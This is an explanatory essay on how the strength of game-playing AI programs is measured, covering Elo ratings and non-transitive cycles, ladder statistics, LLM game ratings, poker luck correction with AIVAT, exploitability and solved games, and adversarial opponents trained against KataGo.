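The rating of Leela Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaGo Zero's published method, rose far above AlphaGo's. In the forum discussion *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a Go player posting as chut noted that it had reached 12,000, compared with about 4,700 for AlphaGo Master. By the time of another discussion, *How strong is leela zero actually?*, Leela Zero's rating had reached 15,000, although one participant guessed that the program was only about as strong as AlphaGo Master.

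Part of that difference is harmless, because Leela Zero's scale started from random play at 0, and a different starting point shifts every rating equally without changing the gaps between them. But if self-play stretches the gaps, they predict the wrong scores against other opponents. The forum posts don't show how much of the 15,000 came from stretching, and measuring that requires games against unrelated opponents.

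Self-play can also produce a program with an obvious weakness. Straka and colleagues report that an earlier program for the online strategy game Generals.io became too aggressive and easy to exploit when it trained only on wins and losses. A version that also received rewards for gaining land and troops won 71.9 per cent of games against it. Their own later program trained only on wins and losses and still became very strong, so self-play does not always lead to this kind of failure.

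### Cycles that a rating cannot represent

Ratings can mispredict results even when every player in a pool has played every other. Suppose A scores 70 per cent against B, B scores 70 per cent against C, and C scores 70 per cent against A. If each pair plays equally often, all three players have the same overall score and get the same rating. The ratings then predict 50 per cent for every pairing, which is off by 20 percentage points.

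Chaining the results gives an even worse answer. A's score against B corresponds to a gap of 147 rating points, and so does B's score against C. A should therefore be 294 points above C and score 84 per cent against it, but A scores 30 per cent.

When A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, the results are non-transitive, and a player's rating depends on who else is in the pool. Suppose A scores 70 per cent against B and 30 per cent against C. If A plays nine games against B for each game against C, its overall score is 66 per cent. If the proportions are reversed, its score falls to 34 per cent, although its play is the same. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) splits a table of results into a transitive part, which ratings can capture, and a cyclic part, which they can't. It also proposes a way of averaging results so that adding extra copies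 of a player doesn't change the average.

How much this matters depends on how common cycles are among strong players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof uses players that first place stones on their own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. Each player reads the other's number and looks up which of them should win, then both play to produce that result. The lookup table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. Nobody would play like this to win, so the proof is little evidence about how common cycles are among strong players.

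For most of the nine games they studied, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players by giving standard search programs different search depths and random seeds, and they included some players that tried to lose. They played them against each other and then sorted them into groups. The first group contained the strategies in the equilibrium mix. They removed those and repeated the process with the rest. A large group means that many different styles are needed to cover the same level of play.

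The groups were largest at medium strength and smaller towards the top and bottom, which gives the spinning-top shape in the title. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found a similar pattern in human games from two chess websites, using several measures. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape for real-world xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

This suggests that ratings of top players are more reliable, but the evidence is limited. The experiments used very small Go boards, such as 3 by 3, because the full game has too many strategies to sample. The pattern also failed in some games that theorists invented for study. In Blotto, where players divide their troops between battlefields, the groups kept growing as play improved. The spinning top may therefore be typical of games people enjoy playing, but not of competition in general.

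Cycles also help explain when self-play works. Czarnecki and colleagues ran a simple learning method that repeatedly added a player able to beat the existing population on average and removed the oldest player. Small populations kept cycling through strategies, but large enough ones reached the strongest strategy in nearly all the games people actually play. A program that plays only its current self has a population of one, so nothing stops it from forgetting how to beat a style it no longer meets.

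Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beats a superhuman Go program but loses to human amateurs, so the amateurs, the opponent and the program form a cycle. The program's rating doesn't reflect this weakness because its normal opponents don't play the way the trained one does.

### How sure is first place? The Generals.io study

Generals.io is a useful test of ratings because its public ladder includes thousands of people. Straka and colleagues studied the two-player game, in which each player expands across a grid, sees only the area near their own territory, and tries to capture the other's base. Both players move every half-second. Straka and colleagues entered one fixed version of their program on the ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026, using two accounts to collect games faster.

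The program won 946 of its 1,147 ranked games, or 82.5 per cent, though a few of those games were against other programs. It won 877 of its 1,069 games against people. Its score fell as these opponents got better, from 88 per cent against those rated below 80 on the site's own scale to 70 per cent against those rated 100 or more. From this trend, Straka and colleagues estimated that an opponent would need a rating of about 132 to win half the games, but the highest-rated person the program played was at 109.

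One of the program's accounts was also first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped the trial. But the site doesn't publish the uncertainty term in its ratings, and some people play under several names. Straka and colleagues therefore collected all ranked two-player games from the period, 173,776 after a few exclusions, and merged accounts whose owners had confirmed the connection. They then started all 14,616 players at 1,500 and recalculated the Elo ratings game by game.

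They did this with three values of K. A higher K makes ratings respond faster but reflect fewer past games, roughly 400/K. To measure their confidence that the program ranked first, they built 20,000 alternative versions of the two months, each by drawing 62 days at random from the real 62, with repeats allowed. They recalculated the ratings for each version and counted how often another player tied or outranked the program.

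| K | Approximate memory | Program's rating | Lead over next player | Chance another player rates as high: everyone | Same chance: players with 100+ games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 games | 2,003 | 154 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 20 games | 2,128 | 137 | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | 10 games | 2,305 | 156 | 25% | 11% |

The program's rating rose by about 300 points between the top row and the bottom, although the games were the same. Its lead hardly changed, but confidence in that lead fell from 99.7 per cent to 75 per cent, because a rating based on the last ten games can put a player on top after one good run.

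K = 10 is probably the best choice here. The program didn't change during the trial, so its early games were as informative as its late ones, and a high K would give most of them little weight. The international chess federation, FIDE, also uses K = 10 for established players rated 2,400 or more. But people's strength changes, and a low K can underrate someone who has recently improved.

Straka and colleagues repeated the exercise with OpenSkill, which estimates each player's skill with a margin of uncertainty. Among players with at least 100 games, the program ranked first under all three settings they tried, with 97.7 to 99.3 per cent confidence. They then let the uncertainty grow while a player was inactive, which was their guess at how the site treats absences. The program stayed first, but the confidence fell to between 65 and 72 per cent. A player who has been away for weeks might have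 become much better or much worse, and with hundreds of players there is a larger chance that at least one is now stronger than the program.

Straka and colleagues' claim of more than 95 per cent confidence under five of six settings holds only among players with at least 100 games and without the adjustment for inactivity. When all players are included, only one of the three Elo settings reaches that level. Straka and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the activity thresholds after the fact.

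It is still unlikely that another player on the ladder was stronger, because the program's results against the two highest-rated people agree with the ratings. Those results correspond to rating gaps of 180 and 100 points. Most of these games are also in the ladder data, so they are a check on the ratings rather than separate evidence.

### Language models in Kaggle Game Arena

Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle, rates large language models (LLMs), general AI systems trained on text. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, contrasts LLMs with chess engines such as Stockfish, which examine millions of positions a second. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the platform's highest chess ratings.

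Newer models have since overtaken them. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) rank 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in ten games, using results up to 11 November 2026, or 8 October for poker. Gemini 4 Carbon is first overall with a rating of 424. Gemini 4 Argon has 361, Claude Fable 5.2 has 356 and GPT-6 Astra has 313. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead is clear, but the confidence intervals of the next two overlap, so their order is uncertain. Gemini 4 Carbon is also first in chess, where Gemini 3 Flash has dropped to twelfth.

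The platform uses chains of comparisons to save money. Once the order of two models is fairly certain, its scheduler assigns fewer games to that pair and more to close pairs. This took 147,015 contests, compared with 384,200 for a full schedule of the same pairs. When Plomecka and colleagues tested the method on an earlier chess tournament of 6,120 games, the scheduler produced almost the same ranking from just 1,462 of them.

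These ratings are good evidence about which models are stronger within the pool, but they don't show how any model compares with people, because every player in the standings is an LLM and Plomecka and colleagues set the weakest model in each game to 0. Gemini 4 Carbon's chess rating of 1,648 therefore can't be compared with a human club player's, even though the numbers are similar. If the weakest model had been set to 1,000, Gemini 4 Carbon would have a rating of 2,648 for the same play, which looks like a grandmaster's.

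Models with similar overall ratings can also be strong at different games. In the first set of results, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were rated almost equally, at 247 and 243. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol in every board game of pure calculation except chess, while GPT-5.6 Sol won at poker and bargaining. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their overall rating assumes models can be ranked in a single order of strength, and that it depends on which models and games they include.

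To link the chess ratings to human ratings, the models would have to play opponents whose human ratings are known. These could be rated people, or weakened engines that have played many rated people, if they were close enough to the models in strength for both sides to win some games. A full-strength engine would be a poor choice because it would probably win almost every game, leaving the size of the gap unknown.

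## Poker: separating skill from luck

A poker hand has as clear a result as a game of chess, but even a thousand hands are weak evidence of who is better, because so much depends on the cards. Good players also choose some bets at random, which adds luck. A bluff may lose a whole stack if the opponent happens to have a strong hand.

Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) write in *DeepStack* that a professional should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g, while a player who folds every hand loses 750. That target is a twentieth of a big blind per hand, but a player can lose 100 or 200 big blinds in a single hand.

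### How many hands a test needs

The calculation starts from the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far a typical hand's result is from the average. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017) had a program play a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against a copy of itself, and the SD was 25.96 chips per hand. The big blind was 2 chips, so the SD was about 13 big blinds, or 13,000 mbb, which is 260 times a professional's edge.

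Luck partly cancels out over many hands. The average of n hands has a standard error of SD / √n, and by the usual convention it differs significantly from zero if it is more than 1.96 standard errors away. Setting the edge equal to 1.96 × SD / √n and solving for n gives the number of hands at which an edge just becomes significant:

n = (1.96 × SD / edge)²

With a standard deviation of 12,980 mbb per hand and an edge of 50 mbb/g, separating skill from luck takes about 259,000 hands. Doubling the edge cuts that number to a quarter, and at an edge of 500 mbb/g it falls to about 2,600.

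Even a match of 259,000 hands would miss a true edge of 50 mbb/g about half the time, because a player with that edge will score below 50 in about half of all such matches. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 529,000 hands. Libratus's four professional opponents played 6,000 hands a day between them, so they would have needed about 88 days.

The SD also depends on the players and on how many chips they start with. In Burch and colleagues' experiment, each player started a hand with 100 big blinds. In the match Moravčík and colleagues organised for their program, DeepStack, players started with 200. The published margin of error for that match implies an SD of about 24 big blinds. With that SD, detecting an edge of 50 mbb/g would take about 870,000 hands.

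### Dealing the same cards twice

One way to reduce the effect of luck is to give both sides the same cards. Carnegie Mellon University did this in 2015, when its program Claudico played four professionals. The organisers put the professionals in pairs and dealt each player the cards that Claudico held against the other member of the pair (Walters and Watts, 2015, *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"*). One player in each pair sat in isolation so that the two could not compare cards.

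Suppose A has two aces against Claudico's two kings, while at the other table Claudico has the aces and B has the kings. If A wins 60 big blinds and B loses 40, A and B are 20 ahead together. Neither side had better cards overall, so the lead comes from how each side played its cards.

Duplicate deals still leave a lot of luck. If B folds the kings early and A's hand ends in a huge pot, the two results no longer offset each other. The method also doesn't remove the luck in random choices, such as a bluff at a bad moment. Each pair of hands counts as one observation instead of two, and the combined result measures the two professionals as a team rather than individually.

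### How AIVAT removes luck

AIVAT, which Burch and colleagues developed, adjusts the results after the match instead of changing the deal. It needs a record of every card, including the ones players kept hidden, and the probabilities with which at least one player chose each action. A program can supply those probabilities, but a person can't. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a value function, which estimates how many chips a player can expect to win or lose from any situation.
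2. For each card dealt, average the estimated values of all the cards that could have come, and subtract the estimated value of the one that did. The difference is the correction. It is negative if the card was lucky and positive if it was unlucky.
3. Do the same for each of the program's decisions, using its recorded probabilities.
4. Replace the result of the program's actual hand with an average over all the hands it could have held, weighted by how likely it was to have played each of them in the same way. The opponent couldn't see the program's cards and so would have acted identically.
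5. Add the corrections to that average.

A one-card game shows how the second step works. A player is equally likely to get a high card, which wins 10 chips, or a low card, which loses 8, so the player's true edge is 1 chip per hand. The value function is slightly wrong and values the high card at +8 and the low card at −8, for an average of 0.

| Card | Estimated value | Correction | Actual result | Adjusted result |
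|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | +8 | 0 − 8 = −8 | +10 | +2 |
| Low | −8 | 0 − (−8) = +8 | −8 | 0 |

The two adjusted results still average 1 chip, but they are now 2 chips apart instead of 18. Suppose the player gets seven high cards and three low ones in ten hands. The raw average is 4.6 chips, which greatly overstates the player's skill. The adjusted average is 1.4.

A worse value function makes the method less effective but doesn't bias it. If someone mixed up the two estimates, the adjusted results would be +18 and −16, which are further apart than the raw results but still average 1. The corrections cancel because each one compares what happened with an average over everything that could have happened, weighted by the true probabilities. Burch and colleagues proved that this holds for the full method with any fixed value function. A player therefore can't get a better adjusted score by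 playing to suit the method. Nobody could correct a company's profits this way, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the events behind them.

The third step treats a decision as a chance event, like the deal of a card. Suppose the opponent has a strong hand, and the program bluffs a quarter of the time in this position and checks (bets nothing) otherwise. The value function puts the bluff at −8 chips and the check at 0, so the average is −2. If the program bluffs, the correction is −2 − (−8) = +6, which compensates it for happening to bluff against a strong hand. If it checks, the correction is −2 − 0 = −2. Over many such hands the corrections average zero, since a quarter of 6 equals three-quarters of 2.

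Burch and colleagues compared the full method with two simpler ones on their million hands. The last column gives the sample size calculated by applying the formula to each standard deviation.

| Method | SD per hand (big blinds) | Hands needed for an edge of 50 mbb/g |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 13.0 | 259,000 |
| Correcting for visible luck in the cards | 10.6 | 174,000 |
| The same, plus averaging over the program's possible hands | 8.0 | 99,000 |
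| AIVAT | 4.0 | 25,000 |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation to about a third, so it needs only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision, because the number of hands required grows with the square of the standard deviation. Correcting for the cards alone achieved a much smaller reduction, so the information about the program's decisions is essential.

These results came from a crude value function that could not distinguish most card situations. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker made for research, Burch and colleagues had a nearly perfect value function and removed 99.8 per cent of the standard deviation when a program played a copy of itself. When the program's opponent called and raised at random, the value function fitted the play less well, and the reduction was between 48 and 75 per cent.

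### Claudico, DeepStack and Libratus

The table gives the main matches from the program's side, with 95 per cent margins of error where the published figures allow them.

| Match | Hands | Chips won (mbb/g) | After AIVAT (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 80,000 | −91 | – |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 44,852 | +492 ± 220 | +486 ± 40 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 120,000 | +147 | – |
| Pluribus against five professionals, 2019 | 10,000 | −70 ± 172 | +48 ± 49 |
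| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional, 2019 | 10,000 | – | +32 ± 29 |

Claudico played 20,000 hands against each of four professionals ranked in the world's top ten at the two-player game. It finished $732,713 in chips behind them overall (Spice and Watts, 2015, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*). Three of the professionals finished ahead of it, including Bjorn Li by $529,033, and the fourth, Jason Les, finished $80,482 behind.

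The professionals were probably better than Claudico, but the match was too short to establish it. Their lead just missed significance, so the university called the match a statistical tie. That is misleading, because the result is consistent with a true lead of anything from about zero to about 180 mbb/g, and most of that range would be a heavy defeat for Claudico.

DeepStack had a much larger margin. Moravčík and colleagues recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 hands online within four weeks. The chip count alone was statistically significant. Adjusting it with AIVAT barely changed the result but cut the margin of error to less than a fifth.

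The correction mattered more for individual players. Eleven of them completed their 3,000 hands, and three finished ahead of DeepStack in chips. After AIVAT, all eleven were behind, ten of them significantly. The best performer, Martin Sturc, had won 515 mbb/g in chips, but his AIVAT estimate was a loss of 70 mbb/g, plus or minus 119, so it is unclear whether he or DeepStack was better.

AIVAT does not measure the opponents' strength, and there are reasons to doubt that they were among the best. Moravčík and colleagues accepted people who described themselves as professionals, and Brown and Sandholm point out that these players did not specialize in the two-player game. The only prizes were 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars for the top three, so players who fell behind early had little reason to concentrate, and they could play up to four games at once. Two of the eleven who finished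 lost about 1,000 mbb/g after AIVAT's correction for luck, which is worse than folding every hand. DeepStack was clearly better than this group, but that doesn't show it was superhuman, and Moravčík and colleagues themselves called it "expert-level".

Libratus faced stronger opposition in January 2017: Dong Kim and Jason Les, who had both played Claudico, and two other specialists, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay. Brown and Sandholm guaranteed each player $20,000 and divided another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four, so a player could still earn more by playing well when the team was far behind.

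Libratus finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead of the professionals, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. It also beat each of them individually. Its average win was 0.147 big blinds per hand (147 mbb/g). With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, an edge of that size needs about 30,000 hands to become statistically significant, and this match had four times as many.

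Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, assuming the hands were independent. They were not fully independent, because both sides adapted. Each night Libratus computed responses to the opening bet sizes its opponents had used most, so the professionals faced a slightly different program each day. The result therefore applies to Libratus with its overnight updates. The margin is large enough that some dependence between hands would probably not change the conclusion, and this match is the most convincing of the poker tests.

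### Pluribus lost chips and still counted as the winner

Pluribus played at tables of six, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will at least break even on average. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports two tests of it.

In the main test, Pluribus played five professionals at a time from a pool of 13, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days. Each professional used the same alias throughout, so the others could learn that player's habits without knowing who it was. Brown and Sandholm divided $50,000 among the professionals according to their results, paying each between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand.

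After AIVAT's adjustment for luck, Pluribus had won 48 mbb/g with a standard error of 25. It lost actual chips, though Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reported that it "went on to win money". *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives the raw result as −70 mbb/g with a standard error of 88, a loss of about 700 big blinds over 10,000 hands.

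Many people would object that a player who loses chips has lost. Poker is appealing as a test because the chip count determines the winner, but here the program's developers set that result aside in favor of their own calculation.

The match was too short for the chip count to show whether the program was a winning player. With a margin of error of 172 mbb/g, the raw result is consistent with a true rate anywhere between a heavy loss and a large win. A program that really wins 48 mbb/g would finish behind in nearly 30 per cent of matches this short, and would lose at least 70 mbb/g in about 9 per cent. Showing an edge of 48 from chips alone would have taken about 129,000 hands, or five months at the same pace. AIVAT estimates the same long-run average with a standard error less than a third as large, so its figure is the better estimate if the two disagree.

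I think this reply is right about the statistics, but the objection still has some force.

Anyone can check a chip count, but outsiders cannot repeat this calculation and must partly trust the developers. It needs the probabilities behind Pluribus's decisions, and Brown and Sandholm did not release the program's code because they feared it would be misused in commercial poker. Kim and Sandholm had only the published hands, so they could correct only for the cards. Their estimates ranged from −22 to −98 mbb/g, with standard errors of 75 or more, which is too imprecise to support or contradict the published figure.

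The evidence is also fairly weak even after the correction. Brown and Sandholm's one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided test would have given about 0.055, just short of significance at the 0.05 level.

In the second test, two professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies had no information about who their opponents were, so they could not deliberately team up against the human. With AIVAT applied, Pluribus won by an average of 32 mbb/g (one-sided p = 0.014). Elias's loss was statistically significant on its own, but Ferguson's was not. Combining the p-values of the two tests with Fisher's method gives about 0.003, so luck is an unlikely explanation for both results.

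It is less certain that Pluribus was better than the best professional. Winning at a table of six shows that a player is better than the average of the other five, and one of those five may be winning too. Brown and Sandholm could not apply AIVAT to the professionals because nobody knows the probabilities with which they choose their actions, and the raw results were too noisy to give any of them a reliable win rate. The tests are good evidence that Pluribus could beat tables of elite professionals, but they don't show how it ranks against each individual player.

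### Why the value function must come first

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased applies to a value function fixed before the results are known. Kim and Sandholm used the 10,000 hands from Pluribus's main test to show what can happen when the function is chosen afterward.

Adjusting the value function to make the results vary as little as possible made Pluribus and all 13 professionals each appear to win more than 2,000 mbb/g, with small standard errors. They cannot all have won, because every chip that one player wins comes from another.

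They then fitted separate value functions to make each player look like a winner or a loser. This worked in both directions for all 14 players, using the same hands, with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰.

Suppose that in the one-card game, an analyst already knows that the player got a high card in one hand. The analyst sets the value of that card to −100 and the value of the low card, which wasn't dealt, to 0. The average is −50, so the correction is −50 − (−100) = +50 chips, as though the player had been very unlucky. If the same two values applied to thousands of hands, the corrections for low cards would cancel this out. But most situations in no-limit hold'em occur only once in 10,000 hands, so the analyst can choose a convenient value for each one separately.

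The remedy is to fix the value function before the match, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. DeepStack's developers trained its value function before play began, so they met this condition if they used that function unchanged in AIVAT. Kim and Sandholm know of no published use of AIVAT that broke the rule, and they state that the Pluribus result was correct. Sandholm is one of Pluribus's two developers, so he has access to the details, but his assurance is not an independent check.

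### Language models at the poker table

General-purpose LLMs were still well below the best poker programs in the first half of 2026. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that approximates equilibrium play. They call GTO Wizard AI superhuman, but their evidence is a 194 mbb/g win over another program, Slumbot, rather than a match against people.

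The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb/g after AIVAT's adjustment for luck. GPT-4, released less than three years earlier, lost 1,362. GPT-5.3 still made some basic errors, such as being wrong in about 2 per cent of hands about whether its two cards were of the same suit.

The correction changed two models' results in the opposite direction to Pluribus's. GPT-5.4 won 290 mbb/g in chips and Claude Opus 4.6 won 209, but after the correction they had lost 178 and 204. The chip counts alone would have suggested that both could beat one of the strongest poker programs available.

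Smaller tests are even less reliable. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) reports results from 100 hands per model against Slumbot. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, won about 1.5 big blinds per hand, while GPT-5 lost 0.7. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the margin of error for each model is about 2.5 big blinds per hand, which is too large to tell which model was better. The software also couldn't read about 30 per cent of Qwen3-4B's answers and replaced them with a check or a call.

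Expert advice improves the models' play considerably. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) wrote software that describes the situation to the model, supplies relevant advice from experienced players, and limits the choice to reasonable actions. Against GTO Wizard AI, GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb/g without this help and 57 with it. The software's rules without any model also lost 132, so the combination did better than either part, and its result should not be credited to GPT-5.5 alone.

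None of these figures shows how LLMs compare with professionals, because neither study had people play GTO Wizard AI under the same conditions. The program also doesn't adapt to its opponents, whereas a human specialist could learn to exploit the models' play, which Provost and colleagues note is predictable. The models might therefore do worse against such a player than their scores suggest. But both studies predate GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which may well have closed more of the gap.

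## Testing the worst case: exploitability and opponents trained to win

Long matches and luck correction can measure a program's average result very precisely, but only against the opponents who took part. Suppose a program wins 99 per cent of its games against a pool of 1,000 players, and then a player joins who has found a trick that beats it every time. If the program plays everyone equally often, its average falls only to 98.9 per cent, even though anyone who learned the trick could win every game against it.

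Testing a program's worst case means looking for the opponent that does best against it, even if that opponent is a poor player in general.

### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

Exploitability is how much a strategy loses, compared with equilibrium play, against the opponent best suited to beat it. Suppose the winner of each game of rock-paper-scissors gains 1 point and the loser loses 1, and a player picks rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. An opponent who always picks paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the player loses an average of 0.25 points per game. Equilibrium play, which picks each move a third of the time, breaks even on average against any opponent, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 points per game.

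| Opponent's choice | Wins | Loses | Average gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Always paper | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Always scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

The best reply is to play paper every time, which gains 0.25 points per game. Equilibrium play would lose nothing on average, so this player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who always picks rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible.

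Ordinary matches can completely hide how exploitable a player is. Moravčík and colleagues point out that in rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player only ties with someone who nearly always picks rock. A tournament can be even more misleading, because the exploitable player may finish higher. If the other entrants pick scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each, a player who always picks rock gains 0.25 points per game against them and finishes above the equilibrium player.

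### What an equilibrium guarantees

The guarantee that an equilibrium player cannot lose on average holds only against a single opponent. That opponent cannot gain by changing strategy, and in a two-player zero-sum game the equilibrium player can lose only what the opponent gains. If one seat has an advantage, as the dealer's does in two-player poker, the players can cancel it by swapping seats.

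With three players the argument fails, even if the game is still zero-sum. Suppose three players each choose A or B, and if one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them 1 chip. Choosing at random with equal probability is an equilibrium, and everyone averages zero. If two of the players both switch to always choosing A, the third, still choosing at random, matches them half the time and pays 2 chips the other half, for an average loss of 1 chip per round. The third player is still following the equilibrium strategy, but an equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing alone. The other two didn't need to communicate, since both could have settled on A by habit.

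This is why the worst-case tests below all involve two players.

### Games with a proof

For a few games, researchers have something better than a test: a proof that covers every possible opponent. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) gave one for checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. The researchers worked backwards from finished games to compute the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. They also searched forwards from the start until the relevant lines of play reached positions with known results. They could skip most positions because showing that a side can draw takes only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

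"Checkers Is Solved" showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and it provided a strategy that never loses with either colour. Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, had played the same team's earlier program, Chinook, in 1994, but he withdrew from the match because of illness and died eight months later. Nobody can say who would have won, but even Tinsley could not have beaten a program that follows the proof.

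The proof also may not contain the winning reply when an opponent makes a losing mistake, so a program that relied on it alone might draw with a beginner. The evidence that checkers programs beat people, rather than just avoid losing, still comes from playing strength. Schaeffer and colleagues judged Chinook much stronger than every human by 1996, 11 years before the proof.

Chess has been solved only for endgames with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Programmers work backwards from checkmate to build tables that give the result of perfect play for every position they cover. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* describes one position in which the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves, far more than a person could plan.

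Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial endgame tablebase for eight pieces, which the free chess site worked on in 2025 and then put online. It takes up 63 tebibytes and covers only 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that people reach in games. The full eight-piece tablebase is "not on the horizon", and a game of chess starts with 32 pieces.

In the positions they cover, the tables can grade single moves, which match results can't do. In a 1976 game, Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew a position that the tables show was a win for White. In a 1984 ending between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, only one move held the draw, and analysts took about thirty years to prove it. However, the new tables leave out the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, so some of their wins might not count in a tournament.

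Poker needs a different kind of proof, because even a perfect player can lose to bad cards. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed a strategy for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Their program repeatedly played itself and adjusted its choices towards those that would have done better. They then calculated that an opponent using the best possible counter-strategy would beat it by an average of only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game, about a fiftieth of what a professional aims to win.

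"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" counts the game as essentially solved if a perfect opponent would win no more than 1 mbb/g, or one thousandth of a big blind per hand, against the strategy on average. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. With a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, even a perfect opponent would have at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after that many hands. A lifetime of play therefore couldn't reliably distinguish the strategy from an exact equilibrium.

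A bound on exploitability gives much stronger assurance than any match against professionals, because it also covers opponents who don't exist yet. But it limits only how much the strategy can lose. A specialist in exploiting beginners might well win more from them than the strategy does.

### A cheaper test for no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁴ in the limit game. Nobody can compute the worst possible opponent for a program that plays it. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed a substitute called local best response, which plays against the program with access to the probabilities behind its decisions:

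1. It starts by treating every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the program, it updates those chances. If the program would make a certain bet with aces but rarely with a weak hand, the bet makes aces more likely.
3. On its own turn, it estimates the value of each available bet from the chance that the program folds and the chance of winning if the program calls. It assumes that nobody bets again afterwards.
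4. It makes the choice with the highest value, and its average winnings over many hands are the result of the test.

Suppose there are 4 big blinds in the pot and the test can either check or bet 4 more. If it bets, the program would fold half the time, and the test would win the 4 in the pot. When the program calls, the test has a 30 per cent chance of winning 8 and a 70 per cent chance of losing 4, an average loss of 0.4. The bet is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.8 big blinds. Checking gives a 40 per cent chance of winning the pot, which is worth 1.6, so the test bets.

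The method is crude because it ignores all later betting. But it plays legal poker, so a worst-case opponent could win at least as much as it does, which makes its winnings a lower bound on exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling ran the test on four programs that had entered an annual computer poker competition: Slumbot, Act1 and two versions of Hyperborean. In its best settings, the test won between 3,302 and 5,062 mbb/g from them. They would have lost only 750 mbb/g by folding every hand. Even when the test could only call or fold, it won more than 400 mbb/g from each.

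The competition results had not revealed this. In 2016, the matches between the top three programs, which included Slumbot and Act1, were all decided by less than 24 mbb/g. Slumbot beat Act1 but was more exploitable. The programs had similar weaknesses because they all worked out their strategies in advance for a simplified game that treated many different hands as the same. None was designed to exploit the errors this caused.

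DeepStack instead worked out its strategy afresh at each decision. Its win over professionals had left open whether it was superhuman. Moravčík and colleagues ran the same test on DeepStack, and the program playing against it lost at least 350 mbb/g under every setting. They acknowledge that this does not prove DeepStack flawless.

A failed attack gives limited reassurance, because the attacking method can lose heavily to a program that is very exploitable. Lisý and Bowling tested their method on a program that distinguished every hand but considered very few bet sizes. When the method could use only those bet sizes, it lost 536 mbb/g, although a full calculation showed that the best opponent under the same restriction would win 90. When it could use 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403. The DeepStack result is good evidence that DeepStack lacked the gross errors of the older programs, but it puts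 no upper limit on what a better opponent could win.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

In Go, the most informative worst-case test used an opponent trained to beat one program, KataGo. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their attacking program started from random play and learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo. It played early, weak versions first, then stronger ones that searched more. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

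The attacker first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early when KataGo played without looking ahead. This lost KataGo the game under the computer scoring rules in use. The researchers blocked the trick by restricting when KataGo could pass. They then trained the attacker again, and it found a more serious weakness.

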